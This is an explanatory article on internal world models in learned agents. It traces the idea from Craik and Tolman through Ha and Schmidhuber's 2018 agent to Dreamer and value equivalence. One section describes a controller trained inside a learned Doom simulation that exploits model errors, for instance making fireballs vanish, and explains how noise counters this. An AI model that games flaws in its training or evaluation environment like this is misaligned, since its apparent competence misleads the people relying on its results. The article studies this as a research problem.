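# Internal World Models in Learned Agents: Ha and Schmidhuber's Proposal and the Evidence Since

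## What is a world model, and where did the idea come from?

A world model is a simplified internal representation of an environment, used by a system that has to act in it. People can judge that a gap in traffic is too short without stepping into it, and one long-standing explanation is that they have a mental model of the road that lets them predict the outcome. Versions of that idea have circulated in psychology and engineering since the 1940s. Its current prominence in artificial intelligence owes much to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which describes agents that act through a learned, compressed model of a video game. Fortune (2026) traced many of today's world-model projects back to that paper. Researchers also ask whether a neural network (a web of simple numerical units whose connection strengths, or weights, come from training) will form such a model when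 nobody has built one into it, and how anyone could tell.

### Agents and environments

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is cleaning a flat. The robot is the *agent*, which receives observations from its *environment*, the flat, and chooses actions in it. Several times a second, the robot receives a camera image, its *observation*, and then chooses an *action*, which is to roll forward, turn left or turn right. The *state* is the set of facts about the flat at one moment that, together with the robot's actions, are enough to determine the probabilities of what happens next. These facts are the robot's position, direction and remaining charge, which doors are open, and where the dust is. The designers also choose a *reward*, a number that scores each step. For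 example, the robot might gain one point for each dirty tile it cleans and lose fifty if its battery dies away from the charger. The *policy* is the rule, here computed by a network, that maps what the robot has observed to its next action. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

Observation and state can come apart. Suppose the bedroom and the study have the same white walls. Facing a wall, the robot gets the same image in both rooms, although only one of them contains the charger. The robot's recent history settles the matter, since a left turn out of the hall leads to the bedroom and a right turn to the study. For this reason a policy usually takes in the whole history of observations and actions and not just the latest image. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the arrangement in a few symbols. Without the ones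 that mark which environment and which task is at issue, they come to this:

- sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ): the next state depends, with some chance involved, on the present state and the action.
- oₜ ~ p(· | sₜ): the observation depends on the state, and may reveal only part of it.
- aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ): the policy π picks an action on the basis of the history hₜ, which consists of all observations and actions so far.

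The agent never receives sₜ itself. Whatever it has by way of a state, its network must work out from hₜ.

### Two things that go by the name

Researchers use "world model" for two things inside an agent. A *state representation* is internal activity that encodes the current state of the environment. In the vacuum cleaner, it might be a few numbers in the network that track the robot's position on the floor plan. A *transition model* is internal machinery that predicts how the state will change after a given action. For example, it might predict that if the robot is in the bedroom doorway, facing out, moving one metre forward will put it in the hall.

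A robot can encode its present state without having a transition model. Imagine a network that works out the robot's position and heading from its history, then uses them to look up an action in what amounts to a table. The robot rolls forward when it is at the bedroom doorway facing out, and turns left at the end of the hall. Training filled in the table by keeping whatever earned reward. The robot steers by its encoded position, but nothing in the network computes where any action would lead. If the owner moves the charger to another room, the table still leads to the old location, even if the robot receives the new one, and only more training will change that. A robot with a transition model could try out routes internally and settle on a good one before moving. This is *planning*, which means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences.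 A network may also contain a transition model and still choose its actions some other way. A transition model without a state encoding is harder to imagine, because the model needs some encoding of the present state to start from.

Researchers currently use the term in both senses. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) also uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. It counts the robot's place on a simplified floor plan as a world model of the real living room if it meets certain formal criteria, and leaves the effects of actions to future work. In reinforcement learning, the term more often means a transition model. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the narrow definition as a learned transition function together with a predictor of reward. The same system can have a world model in one sense but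 not the other. Li and colleagues remark in a footnote that the networks Ha and Schmidhuber called world models do not necessarily contain one under Li and colleagues' definition.

### Agents with and without a built-in model

A *model-based agent* has a component designed or trained to predict the environment. Its builders decide where this model sits and how it learns, so, as Li and colleagues put it, "there is no mystery involved". There is little doubt that the model exists, though one can still ask how well it predicts.

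A *model-free agent* has no such component. The robot tries things, and the training procedure changes the network's weights so that actions which tended to precede reward become more likely. The procedure never scores predictions about the flat. If something like a floor plan turns up in the trained network anyway, nobody put it there, and it is most likely there because it helped to earn reward. We would then learn something about what competent action requires, or at least about what training tends to find, which makes the question more interesting for agents of this kind. Li and colleagues cite work from 2023 reporting neural "maps" in navigation agents that learned without any explicit model.

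Competence can also come from *heuristics*, rules that give the right output in many cases without representing the state that makes it right. A robot vacuum cleaner that follows the rule "keep the wall on your right" can get around many flats without a floor plan. With a few dozen such rules, it might clean as well for months as a robot that has one. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* gives robustness as the practical reason to care about the difference, since a consistent map allows a detour when something blocks the way and a patchwork of local rules may not. Performance under familiar conditions therefore reveals little about whether an agent has a world model, so much of the research examines the inside of the network or changes the conditions.

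### From small-scale models to neural networks

Histories of the idea usually start with the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), Craik observed that thought can predict events and split the process into three steps. A person translates an outside process into symbols, derives further symbols from them by reasoning, and translates the result back into a statement about the world. Craik noticed that machines already did this. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys and levers, combined several oscillations into one that closely matched the rise and fall of the water at a given place. Although it looked nothing like a tide, Craik considered it a model because it had a similar "relation-structure", meaning that it worked in the same way as the process it imitated in the respects that mattered at the time.

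Craik hypothesized that nervous systems do the same. An organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality "and of its own possible actions" in its head could try out alternatives, pick the best and prepare for situations before they arose. Because it includes actions, this is a transition model, and Craik intended it for planning. He offered the hypothesis as a conjecture and called the anatomical and electrical evidence then available scanty.

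In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), the American psychologist Edward Tolman reviewed maze experiments that fit poorly with the view that an animal learns only a series of rewarded turns. In some of them, rats wandered through a maze for days without finding food at the end. Once experimenters put food there, the rats' errors dropped sharply, as if they had been learning the layout all along. Tolman proposed that the rats had formed something like a map. Such a map is a world model in both senses, because it represents where the animal is and shows where each path would take it. Delmore's *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* disputes the common reading of the article as Tolman's break with behaviourism, the school that tied psychology to observable behaviour, and places it within an older quarrel among behaviourists. It may therefore be a mistake to count Tolman as a founder of the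 psychology of inner representations.

Ha and Schmidhuber open their paper with a remark by Jay Forrester, a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who built computer simulations of companies and cities. Forrester (1971) observed in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* that nobody has a city or a government in his head; a person has "only selected concepts and relationships" that represent the real system. Ha and Schmidhuber quote a slightly different wording and use it to introduce how people cope with more information than they can handle. Forrester's own purpose was to show the limits of mental models. He thought they were fuzzy, incomplete and liable to change within a single conversation, and that people were bad at working out what their own models imply. When his group turned one person's assumptions into a computer model, the simulated system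 usually did not behave as that person had expected, even though the person had agreed to every assumption.

As Forrester's word "selected" implies, any model leaves things out, and what it can leave out depends on its use. A vacuum cleaner's floor plan omits the curtains and the height of the ceiling, but a robot that changes light bulbs would need the ceiling height and could ignore the dust. Zhu gives the example of weather forecasting, where a mathematical model of the atmosphere captures only the aspects that bear on the forecast. Craik noted that every working model must break down somewhere because it differs from its original. So a gap in an agent's model doesn't prove that the agent lacks one, and it counts against the model only if the agent needs the missing fact for its task.

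Early artificial intelligence researchers wrote world models by hand. Around 1970, the program SHRDLU answered questions about toy blocks on a table by consulting a model its programmer had written, but hand-written models did not scale to messier settings. By the late 1980s, as Quanta Magazine recounts, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them and held that "the world is its own best model," meaning that a robot that can look at the world again has little need for an internal copy of it. His objection is still a good reason to question the assumption that a capable agent must have a model.

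Others wanted the network to learn the model for itself. In the 1990 conference paper *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, Schmidhuber connected two recurrent networks, which carry a memory by feeding their earlier activity back in as input. One, the controller, produced actions. The other, the model network, received the latest input and the controller's action and predicted the next input, including signals from "pain" and "pleasure" units that indicated how well things were going. Training reduced the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual inputs.

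This design used the model to work out how the controller should change after a failure. When a pole topples off a cart, the event carries no information about how a slightly different push would have changed the outcome. A model network makes it possible to calculate this. Starting from the pain signal, one can work backwards through the model to the controller's action, find which small changes to the controller's weights would have reduced the pain, and make them. The model helped train the controller, but the controller did not consult it when choosing an action.

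Two students, Josef Hochreiter and Klaus Bergner, ran the experiments, and the results were modest. In one experiment, the controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart without any information about speeds. Before learning, the pole stayed up for about 25 time steps on average; after a few hundred trials, some runs passed 1,000. But the best of these results came from using the known equations of the cart and pole instead of the learned model. In a simpler test, where the controller had to learn to behave like a switch with a memory, 20 of 30 runs with a learned model succeeded within a million steps. Schmidhuber also reported Michael Jordan's observation, which has held up, that the controller can improve even when the model is imperfect.

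At the same conference, Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, presented a system that planned with a learned model. One network produced a sequence of actions, and the system then improved it by running it through a chain of copies of the model. A year later Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, gave the definition that surveys still cite, in which the "world model" is an additional module that learns to predict future inputs from earlier pairs of inputs and actions. He credited earlier designs by Paul Werbos, Jordan and Richard Sutton, among others. He added curiosity by giving the controller extra reward whenever its actions improved the model's reliability. This drew the controller towards parts of the environment that the model could still learn and away from parts that were already familiar or purely random. In an artificial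 world of 100 states, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. Ha and Schmidhuber describe their 2018 article as a distillation of this line of work from 1990 to 2015, and they built a transition model in the same tradition.

### A wider use of the term

In recent years the term "world model" has spread to systems that are not agents. In December 2023 Runway described its video generator Gen-2 as a very early and limited world model in *Introducing General World Models* (2023). Two months later OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) presented Sora, which produces up to a minute of video from a written prompt, as a step towards general simulators of the physical world, but acknowledged that it got the shattering of glass wrong. Physics engines and learned games that people can play are now also called world models. World Labs, which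 builds such systems, lists the term among the "most overloaded terms in AI" in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026).

The subject here is the narrower, older question of whether an agent's network contains a state representation, a transition model or neither, and whether this affects the agent's behavior.

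## What did Ha and Schmidhuber build, and what did it show?

Ha and Schmidhuber split their agent into three networks. V, for vision, compresses each video frame into a latent vector, a short list of numbers. M, for memory, predicts the next latent vector. C, the controller, chooses the actions. V and M have millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from recorded play without reward information. C has about a thousand parameters and learned from reward alone.

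Ha and Schmidhuber split the agent this way to deal with the problem of credit assignment. If a car leaves the road after several hundred steering decisions, the final score gives little indication of which decision was at fault, let alone which of several million weights to change. Prediction is easier to learn from because each new frame provides the correct answer to compare with the prediction. They therefore trained the large networks to compress and predict, leaving the controller a problem small enough to solve by trial and error.

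### The three parts

After resizing, a frame has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. V is a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the frame and a decoder tries to rebuild it. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each entry of the latent vector z, and V draws the entry at random from the bell curve they define. The latent vector has 32 entries in the car-racing game and 64 in the Doom game. Training reduces the squared difference between the original frame and the rebuilt one. It also penalizes bell curves that are far from a standard one, which limits how much detail z can carry. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) add in the conference version of the work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, that this penalty makes the system more tolerant of unrealistic latent vectors that M generates.

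V processes one frame at a time, so z contains nothing about how fast anything is moving. M is a recurrent network, and its hidden state h, a list of 256 numbers in car racing and 512 in Doom, carries traces of earlier frames and actions. At each step M takes in the current latent vector, the action and its own hidden state, and outputs a probability distribution for the next latent vector:

P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

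This makes M a transition model, although it predicts V's compressed code and not the state of the game itself. The distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, which means a weighted sum of bell curves. M outputs five of them for each entry zᵢ, each with a weight π, a centre μ and a width σ:

p(zᵢ) = Σₖ πᵢₖ · N(zᵢ; μᵢₖ, σᵢₖ²), with k running from 1 to 5

The mixture is useful when there are distinct possible outcomes, such as a monster in Doom shooting a fireball or not. A single bell curve would tend to centre on an average of the two outcomes, which matches neither, whereas a mixture can place one curve on each. To generate a future, M draws a latent vector from the distribution, and the *temperature* τ controls how random the draw is. Low values concentrate the draws near the centre of the most probable curve, while high values widen the curves and make the less probable ones more likely to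 be chosen.

C multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, with no intermediate layer:

aₜ = W [zₜ hₜ] + b

Here [zₜ hₜ] is the latent vector and the hidden state joined end to end, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. In car racing, 288 inputs and three outputs (steering, accelerator and brake) require 864 weights, and the three constants bring the total to 867 parameters. In Doom, C also takes M's memory cells, a second internal list, as input. It has a single output, which the program translates into moving left, staying put or moving right.

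| Part | Parameters in car racing | Parameters in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| V | 4,348,547 | 4,446,915 |
| M | 422,368 | 1,678,785 |
| C | 867 | 1,088 |

Ha and Schmidhuber trained C with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws 64 candidate sets of weights from a probability distribution and tests each one on the agent for 16 rollouts. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates with the best average score, and draws again. The method needs only the total reward of each rollout, but it works well only for up to a few thousand parameters, so C had to be small.

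When the agent plays, V encodes the frame as a latent vector z, C computes an action from z and M's hidden state h, the game advances one step, and M updates h using z and the action. The agent never uses M's actual predictions.

### Car racing

The car-racing game generates a new track for every rollout and shows it from above. The agent earns reward for covering as many track tiles as it can in the least time, and the game counts as solved when the agent averages 900 points over 100 rollouts. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rollouts of an agent that acted at random, trained V on the frames, and then trained M on the resulting latent vectors and actions. Training each model took less than an hour on one graphics processor. They then evolved C in the real game.

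To find out what M contributed, they also tested controllers that received only z. In the results, the number after ± gives the spread across 100 rollouts:

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| V alone | 632 ± 251 |
| V alone, with a hidden layer in C | 788 ± 141 |
| V and M | 906 ± 21 |

With V alone, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Adding a hidden layer of 40 units to C gave it 1,443 parameters, more than the full agent's controller had, but the score was still well below 900. With M added, the car drove steadily and the agent passed the 900 threshold. Earlier agents trained by standard deep reinforcement learning had averaged between 343 and 652, and the best entry on the public leaderboard had scored 838. Ha and Schmidhuber knew of no earlier solution to the task.

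The model made a very small controller sufficient, but the controller still needed a lot of practice in the real game. According to the supplement to the conference version, the best controller first passed 900 in a test over 1,024 rollouts after 1,800 generations. With 64 candidates per generation and 16 rollouts per candidate, training it took about 1.8 million rollouts of the real game, compared with the 10,000 used for V and M.

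### Learning inside the simulation

In the second experiment, M replaced the game. The game was *Take Cover*, a scenario in the research platform VizDoom in which monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the agent. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved when the average score is above 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber again recorded 10,000 random rollouts and trained V and M on them, but this time they also trained M to predict whether the agent would die in the next frame. M could then replace the game, because given an action it produced the next latent vector and either ended the rollout or continued it. They evolved C entirely within this simulation, which needed no images because M generates latent vectors directly.

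The simulation reproduced much of the game. The view shifted when C moved left, and walls stopped C at both ends of the room. M could simulate several fireballs in flight at once, but it could not keep track of the number of monsters. Even so, C survived for an average of 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game, both above the threshold and the leaderboard's best of 820. It did better in the real game because Ha and Schmidhuber had made the simulation noisier than the original.

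This is their strongest evidence that a learned transition model can be useful. C learned to dodge fireballs entirely from M, so M must have captured enough of how fireballs and walls behave for the skill to transfer. But survival times varied widely, with a spread of 556 steps, and the game took place in one small room where random play exposed M to everything that mattered. Ha and Schmidhuber also didn't try training C in the real game, so we can't compare simulated practice with real practice.

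### How a controller exploits a flawed model

In early experiments, C learned a trick that does not work in Doom itself. By moving in a certain way, the agent kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all in some rollouts, and when a fireball did begin to form, its movements made the fireball vanish.

Search tends to find errors like this. For any controller c, one can write its score in the simulation as

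simulated score(c) = real score(c) + error(c)

where the error is positive if the model flatters that controller. CMA-ES keeps the candidates with the highest simulated scores. Some of these play well, and others do well only because the model errs in their favour, and nothing inside the simulation distinguishes the two. The more candidates the search goes through, the more likely it is to come across a large favourable error, even if the model is accurate for most behaviour. M had learned from random play, and a controller that gets better at surviving reaches situations that random play rarely produced, where M's predictions are less reliable.

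C's access to M's hidden state made the problem worse. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to a player being able to inspect the game engine's internal memory as well as the screen. C's actions feed into M's next hidden state, so evolution could find sequences of actions that push the simulation into a favorable state.

Their remedy was to raise the temperature. They evolved controllers at five settings and then tested each in the real game over 100 rollouts:

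| Temperature τ | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At 0.10, the controller survived almost indefinitely in the simulation but did slightly worse in the real game than an agent acting at random, which averaged 210. Randomness helps because a trick usually depends on the model responding in one particular way. If a movement extinguishes the fireball in one rollout but fails in the next, the controller gains less from it than from stepping out of the way, which works in both. With too much randomness, fireballs become so unpredictable that the controller can learn little, which may explain the lower score at 1.30.

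The results at the two lowest temperatures are less clear evidence of exploitation than they seem. At 0.10, M draws almost exclusively from the most probable curve in each mixture, and the curve for "the monster shoots" is seldom the most probable. Fireballs therefore never appear, whatever C does, so C's survival there doesn't show that it exploited the simulation. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence because that outcome depended on how the agent moved.

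Finding the best temperature also requires tests in the real game. The simulated scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, so they cannot be used to identify 1.15 as the best choice. A designer who could not run real-game tests would have to guess, and the agent fails at 0.50 but achieves a record score at 1.15.

### Did prediction help the driver?

Because Ha and Schmidhuber built M into the agent, their experiments could only show whether a transition model is useful, and the agent used M differently in the two games. In Doom, C learned from futures that M generated. In car racing, M generated no futures for C, which just reacted to M's hidden state. This is not planning, as Ha and Schmidhuber acknowledge, and they compare the agent to a racing driver who acts on instinct. They explain the improvement in score from 632 to 906 by saying that the hidden state contains information about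 what will probably happen next, since M computes its prediction from it.

The comparison behind this explanation removes two things at once, because a controller without M loses both M's predictive training and any memory of earlier frames. Each latent vector comes from a single frame, which doesn't show the car's speed or whether it is starting to skid. Any network that retained some information from earlier frames might supply what is missing, even if it had never been trained to predict.

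Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan (2018) tested this possibility in *Reproducing "World Models"*. They rebuilt the agent and ran two versions, one with M trained as usual and one with M's weights left at their random starting values. They trained V and C as before in both.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| M trained to predict | 860 ± 120 |
| M untrained | 870 ± 120 |

The ten-point difference is far smaller than the spread in scores. An untrained M predicts nothing useful, but its hidden state still depends on the current latent vector and action, as well as earlier ones. The hidden state therefore differs between a fast-moving car and a stationary one, and evolution can find weights for C that use this difference. Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan conclude that even a random recurrent network holds enough temporal information for this game. They had also noticed during training that M quickly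 learned the easy part of the dynamics but mostly failed to capture long-term effects and multiple possible futures.

That removes most of the support for the claim that prediction made the car drive better. The original experiment demonstrated the value of memory. Some doubt remains because the reproduction never reached 906, which its authors attribute to the reduced CMA-ES settings they used because they lacked computing power. A well-trained M might still have made the difference between 870 and 906, or accounted for the much smaller spread in the original result. But these figures don't establish that, and the burden of proof is on those who claim that prediction matters.

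The car-racing result does not affect the Doom result, because an M with random weights would produce noise where the fireballs should be, and a controller could learn nothing about Doom from it. The case for a learned transition model therefore rests on the Doom experiment, which used M to generate experience. The car-racing result also shows how easily a component can get credit for the wrong reason. The agent relied on the network that contained its transition model, but it drove about as well when that network could not predict.

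### A controller that may ignore its model

Schmidhuber had already proposed a more ambitious relationship between C and M in *On Learning to Think* (2015). He objected to simulating the future one time step at a time, since people planning a trip do not imagine every footstep. Such simulation also works well only in nearly deterministic environments, and even there the agent has to simulate many complete futures to find a good one.

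In the proposal, C and M are both recurrent networks. M first learns to compress and predict everything the agent has experienced, and then its weights stay fixed while C learns. C gets additional connections that lead into M and back out again, and their weights belong to C. Leaving out the inputs from the weights themselves, one step looks like this:

- C(t+1) = f(C(t), M(t), sense(t)): the controller's next internal state depends on its own present state, on M's, and on the current input.
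- M(t+1) = g(C(t), M(t)): M's next internal state depends in turn on C's.

C can thus send M a pattern as a query and read the resulting activity inside M, before or while it acts. The query can be for something other than the next frame. If a unit in M has learned to respond to an abstract feature of a situation, C may learn to activate that unit directly and move on to what typically follows, skipping the details in between. Another unit lets C disconnect M from the outside world for a while and use it only for internal computation. C can also learn to set the connections to zero and not use M at all.

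The argument that this should help comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. Let p be the program that M has learned and q a program that solves C's task. K(q | p) is the length of the shortest program that produces q when p is available. If p contains a lot of information relevant to the task, K(q | p) is small, and a search that can use M should find a solution much sooner than a search from scratch. Schmidhuber's example is a robot that has to put toys in boxes and whose M has learned from videos of people doing the same. M should contain detectors for typical movements that C can reuse, even though human arms differ from robot arms.

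The argument's weak point is the condition that C can quickly find and extract the useful part of M. Schmidhuber acknowledges that this search itself takes time and that in some applications M may be hard for C to use. The 2015 report contains no experiments. It also describes simpler arrangements, in which C receives M's activity as input and may be a plain linear network, and the 2018 agent is much closer to these. Ha and Schmidhuber point out this difference themselves, explaining that their C cannot send queries to M and that in Doom, M's step-by-step predictions are essential for training C.

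Even if M is accurate, C may not use it. To find out, one would have to examine the connections or interfere with M and observe what C does.

### From Dreamer to Dreamer 4

Ha and Schmidhuber expected their procedure to fail in more complicated environments, because random play reveals only a small part of them. An agent that moves at random will never reach the second level of a difficult game, so its model will not cover that level. They proposed a loop in which the agent collects experience, improves the model, improves the controller inside the model, and then repeats the process. They also saw a problem in training V separately, because nothing in that training picks out the details that matter for the task. In Doom, V reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, but in car racing it failed to reproduce the road tiles that the agent was rewarded for covering.

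The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, address both problems. *KAN-Dreamer* (2025), a paper on alternative networks for these agents, traces the approach back to *World Models* and describes the first Dreamer as learning its policy entirely from imagined trajectories. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced the third version, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, reporting results on more than 150 tasks with one fixed set of settings. They published the work in Nature in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

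DreamerV3 still has an encoder, a recurrent network and a policy network, but they learn at the same time. The core of its model consists of three steps:

- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁): a recurrent network updates its memory from the previous code and action.
- zₜ ~ q(· | hₜ, xₜ): when a real input xₜ is available, an encoder draws the code from the memory and the input.
- ẑₜ ~ p(· | hₜ): without an input, a predictor draws the code from the memory alone.

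Training moves the predictor's distribution p towards the encoder's distribution q and, more weakly, q towards p. This makes the codes easier to predict, which could not happen in 2018 because V was fully trained before M's training began. Other networks reconstruct the input and predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

The policy network, or *actor*, learns from imagined trajectories 16 steps long, each starting from a situation the agent has encountered in the real game. A *critic* network estimates the reward expected after the sixteenth step, so the actor can account for later consequences. Errors have less room to build up because the simulations are short and start from real situations. Unlike Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller, the agent also keeps playing the real game with its latest policy, so a trick that works only in the model soon produces experience that contradicts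 the model.

The best-known test was collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which requires an agent to find or make a series of 12 items in a newly generated world. All of the DreamerV3 agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human examples, while the other algorithms they compared got no further than an iron pickaxe. According to Scientific American (2025), DreamerV3 took about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, while an expert human player needs 20 to 30 minutes.

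In an experiment on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3's internal codes either without the signal from reconstructing the input or without the signals from predicting reward and value. DreamerV3 depended mostly on the reconstruction signal. Learning about the environment for its own sake therefore mattered more than learning about reward, but the experiment doesn't separate the contribution of prediction from that of compression. When DreamerV3 acts, its actor responds to the current code and memory, as C did in 2018, without simulating anything.

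Dreamer 4 returned to the conditions of the Doom experiment, in which the agent learns without interacting with the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of recorded human play in Minecraft and a model with two billion parameters, several hundred times as many as V and M had together. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, replaced the recurrent network. The model first learned to predict video, then to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, the policy practised within the model, whose weights stayed fixed.

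This agent had no real play to correct it, so it was as exposed to the model's errors as the agent in Doom, and its designers used more than noise to protect it. They penalized the policy for departing from the imitation of human players, which kept it near situations covered by the model's training data. They also trained the video predictions on ordinary play rather than selected successes, since a model trained mostly on successes will generate futures that are too optimistic. And they prevented the predictions from depending on the agent's current task, so that the model would not predict diamonds just because the agent was looking for them.

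In 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and obtained a diamond in 0.7% of episodes. No agent had previously obtained a diamond by learning from recorded data alone. The most informative comparison is between agents that all learned by imitation. The one that started from the video model did better than one that started from scratch and one built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model. This is evidence, which the car racing experiment did not provide, that learning to predict helped the agent to act. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the video model had learned from the full dataset, whereas the agent that started from scratch had only the successful stretches. Practice within the model improved the results further, especially for the items that were hardest to get.

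Human players who attempted 16 tasks inside the model completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model of Minecraft. But the new model's predictions are based on only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change into others.

Work in 2026 has extended the idea to new settings. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Ding, 2026) presents language models trained on more than ten million recorded interactions to simulate the software environments in which AI agents work. Agents that practised in these simulations improved more than agents trained only in the real environments. Hafner now runs Embo, a start-up whose team includes developers of Dreamer. In November 2026 it announced plans for a robot model that learns from internet video and practises motor skills in imagined scenarios, but it has not yet published results (Embo, 2026).

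Other researchers have the agent consult its model when it chooses an action. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one network proposes states that the agent could reach from its current one, and a planner links these into a route. A second network works out the actions needed to get from each state to the next. On long navigation and manipulation tasks, this design performed 135% better than planning with a single step-by-step model, in which small errors add up. It goes some way towards the abstract planning that Schmidhuber asked for in 2015, but he wanted the controller to discover for itself how to use the model, and here the designers specified it.

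## How much of the environment does a useful model have to keep?

Ha and Schmidhuber's V kept irrelevant bricks but lost road tiles that mattered to the task. Reinforcement learning theory gives designers exact criteria for which details an agent can safely lose, and some of these criteria allow a model to be wrong about what happens next.

### Merging states that behave alike

A simple example is a grid world, a standard toy environment, with three squares in a row. A robot can move left or right, and stays where it is if it runs into a wall. Moving from square 2 to square 3, where the charger is, earns one point and ends the run. No other move earns anything. The walls are either all red or all blue, and switch colour after every move. The state consists of the robot's square and the wall colour, so there are six states.

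The colour makes no difference to the robot's task, so we can drop it and keep three states, one per square. A *state abstraction* is a function that does this kind of merging by assigning each state to a group, or block. The strictest common test of whether a merger is safe is *bisimulation*, which the survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) also calls model-irrelevance abstraction. Two states s and s′ may share a block only if, for every action a,

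- R(s, a) = R(s′, a): the action earns the same reward in both;
- P(B | s, a) = P(B | s′, a) for every block B: the action is equally likely to lead to each block from both.

Moving right from square 1 leads to square 2 and switches the wall color, from red to blue or from blue to red. The two resulting states are in the same block, and neither move earns anything, so the merger passes the test. Merging squares 1 and 2 would fail, because moving right earns a point only from square 2.

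*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that finds the coarsest safe grouping by repeatedly splitting a rougher one. If we group the states by reward alone, squares 1 and 3 end up together, since no move from either earns a point. But moving right from square 1 leads to square 2, while a run that has finished at square 3 stays there, so that block has to split. The resulting three blocks need no further splitting, and a plan that is best for them is also best for the original six states. With ten wall panels, each red or blue, there would be 3,072 states but still only three blocks.

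The merger depends on the reward, however. If the robot also earned a point for reaching the charger while the walls were blue, it would need to know the colour.

### Models that are wrong but give the right values

A bisimulation still has to get the transitions between blocks right. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask for less. They start from how planning methods use a model, which is usually to estimate values. The *value* of a state under a policy π is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with each later step multiplied by a further discount factor γ, say 0.9. Given a provisional list of values v, one can improve it by looking one step ahead:

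T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here π supplies the action a, the environment supplies the next state s′, and E stands for the average over both. Repeating this *Bellman update* leads to the true values of the policy. A model with its own predictions of rewards and next states gives its own update, T̃_π. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

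T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

Suppose the robot's model predicts that the walls never change colour, so its prediction of the next state is wrong after every move. Under the policy "always move right", square 2 is worth 1 and square 1 is worth 0.9, whatever the colour. When the model predicts a move from square 1 to square 2, the predicted state has the wrong colour but the same value as the real one, so the update still comes to 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The updates are also correct for every other policy that ignores the colour, and a robot that plans with this model will go straight to the charger.

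Under the policy "move right if the walls are red and left if they are blue", a robot that starts on square 1 of the real grid with red walls moves to square 2, finds blue walls, moves back and repeats this forever, so the policy has a value of 0. In the model, the walls stay red and the robot reaches the charger, so the policy has a value of 0.9. The same model is therefore value equivalent for one set of policies and badly wrong for another.

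Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of value-equivalent models until only a perfect model is left. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), required a model to get only the policies' values right, instead of the updates for arbitrary functions. Many models can meet this requirement even when the set includes all policies, and planning with any of them gives a policy that is optimal in the real environment. If a feature never affects the value of the policies considered, the model can give it any behaviour.

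When a model is too small to capture everything, accuracy and usefulness can conflict. The 2020 paper has an example with three states, which we can picture as a home square with a side square to its left and another to its right. Every move that ends at home earns a point, and every move from a side square leads home. At home the robot chooses between actions A and B. Suppose the model can express only predictions that make "home" and "right" equally likely:

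| | Home | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, true probabilities | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| A, model that best fits the transitions | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| A, value-equivalent model | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| B, true probabilities | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| B, model that best fits the transitions | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| B, value-equivalent model | 30% | 40% | 30% |

A is the better action because it is more likely to end at home. An agent planning with the model that best fits the transitions would choose B. With the value-equivalent model, it would choose A, because that model gets the home column right and its errors make no difference when the two side squares are worth the same. In experiments with small navigation, catching and pole-balancing tasks, Grimm and colleagues found that agents generally did better with models trained for value equivalence than with models trained to fit the transitions, especially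 when the models had little capacity.

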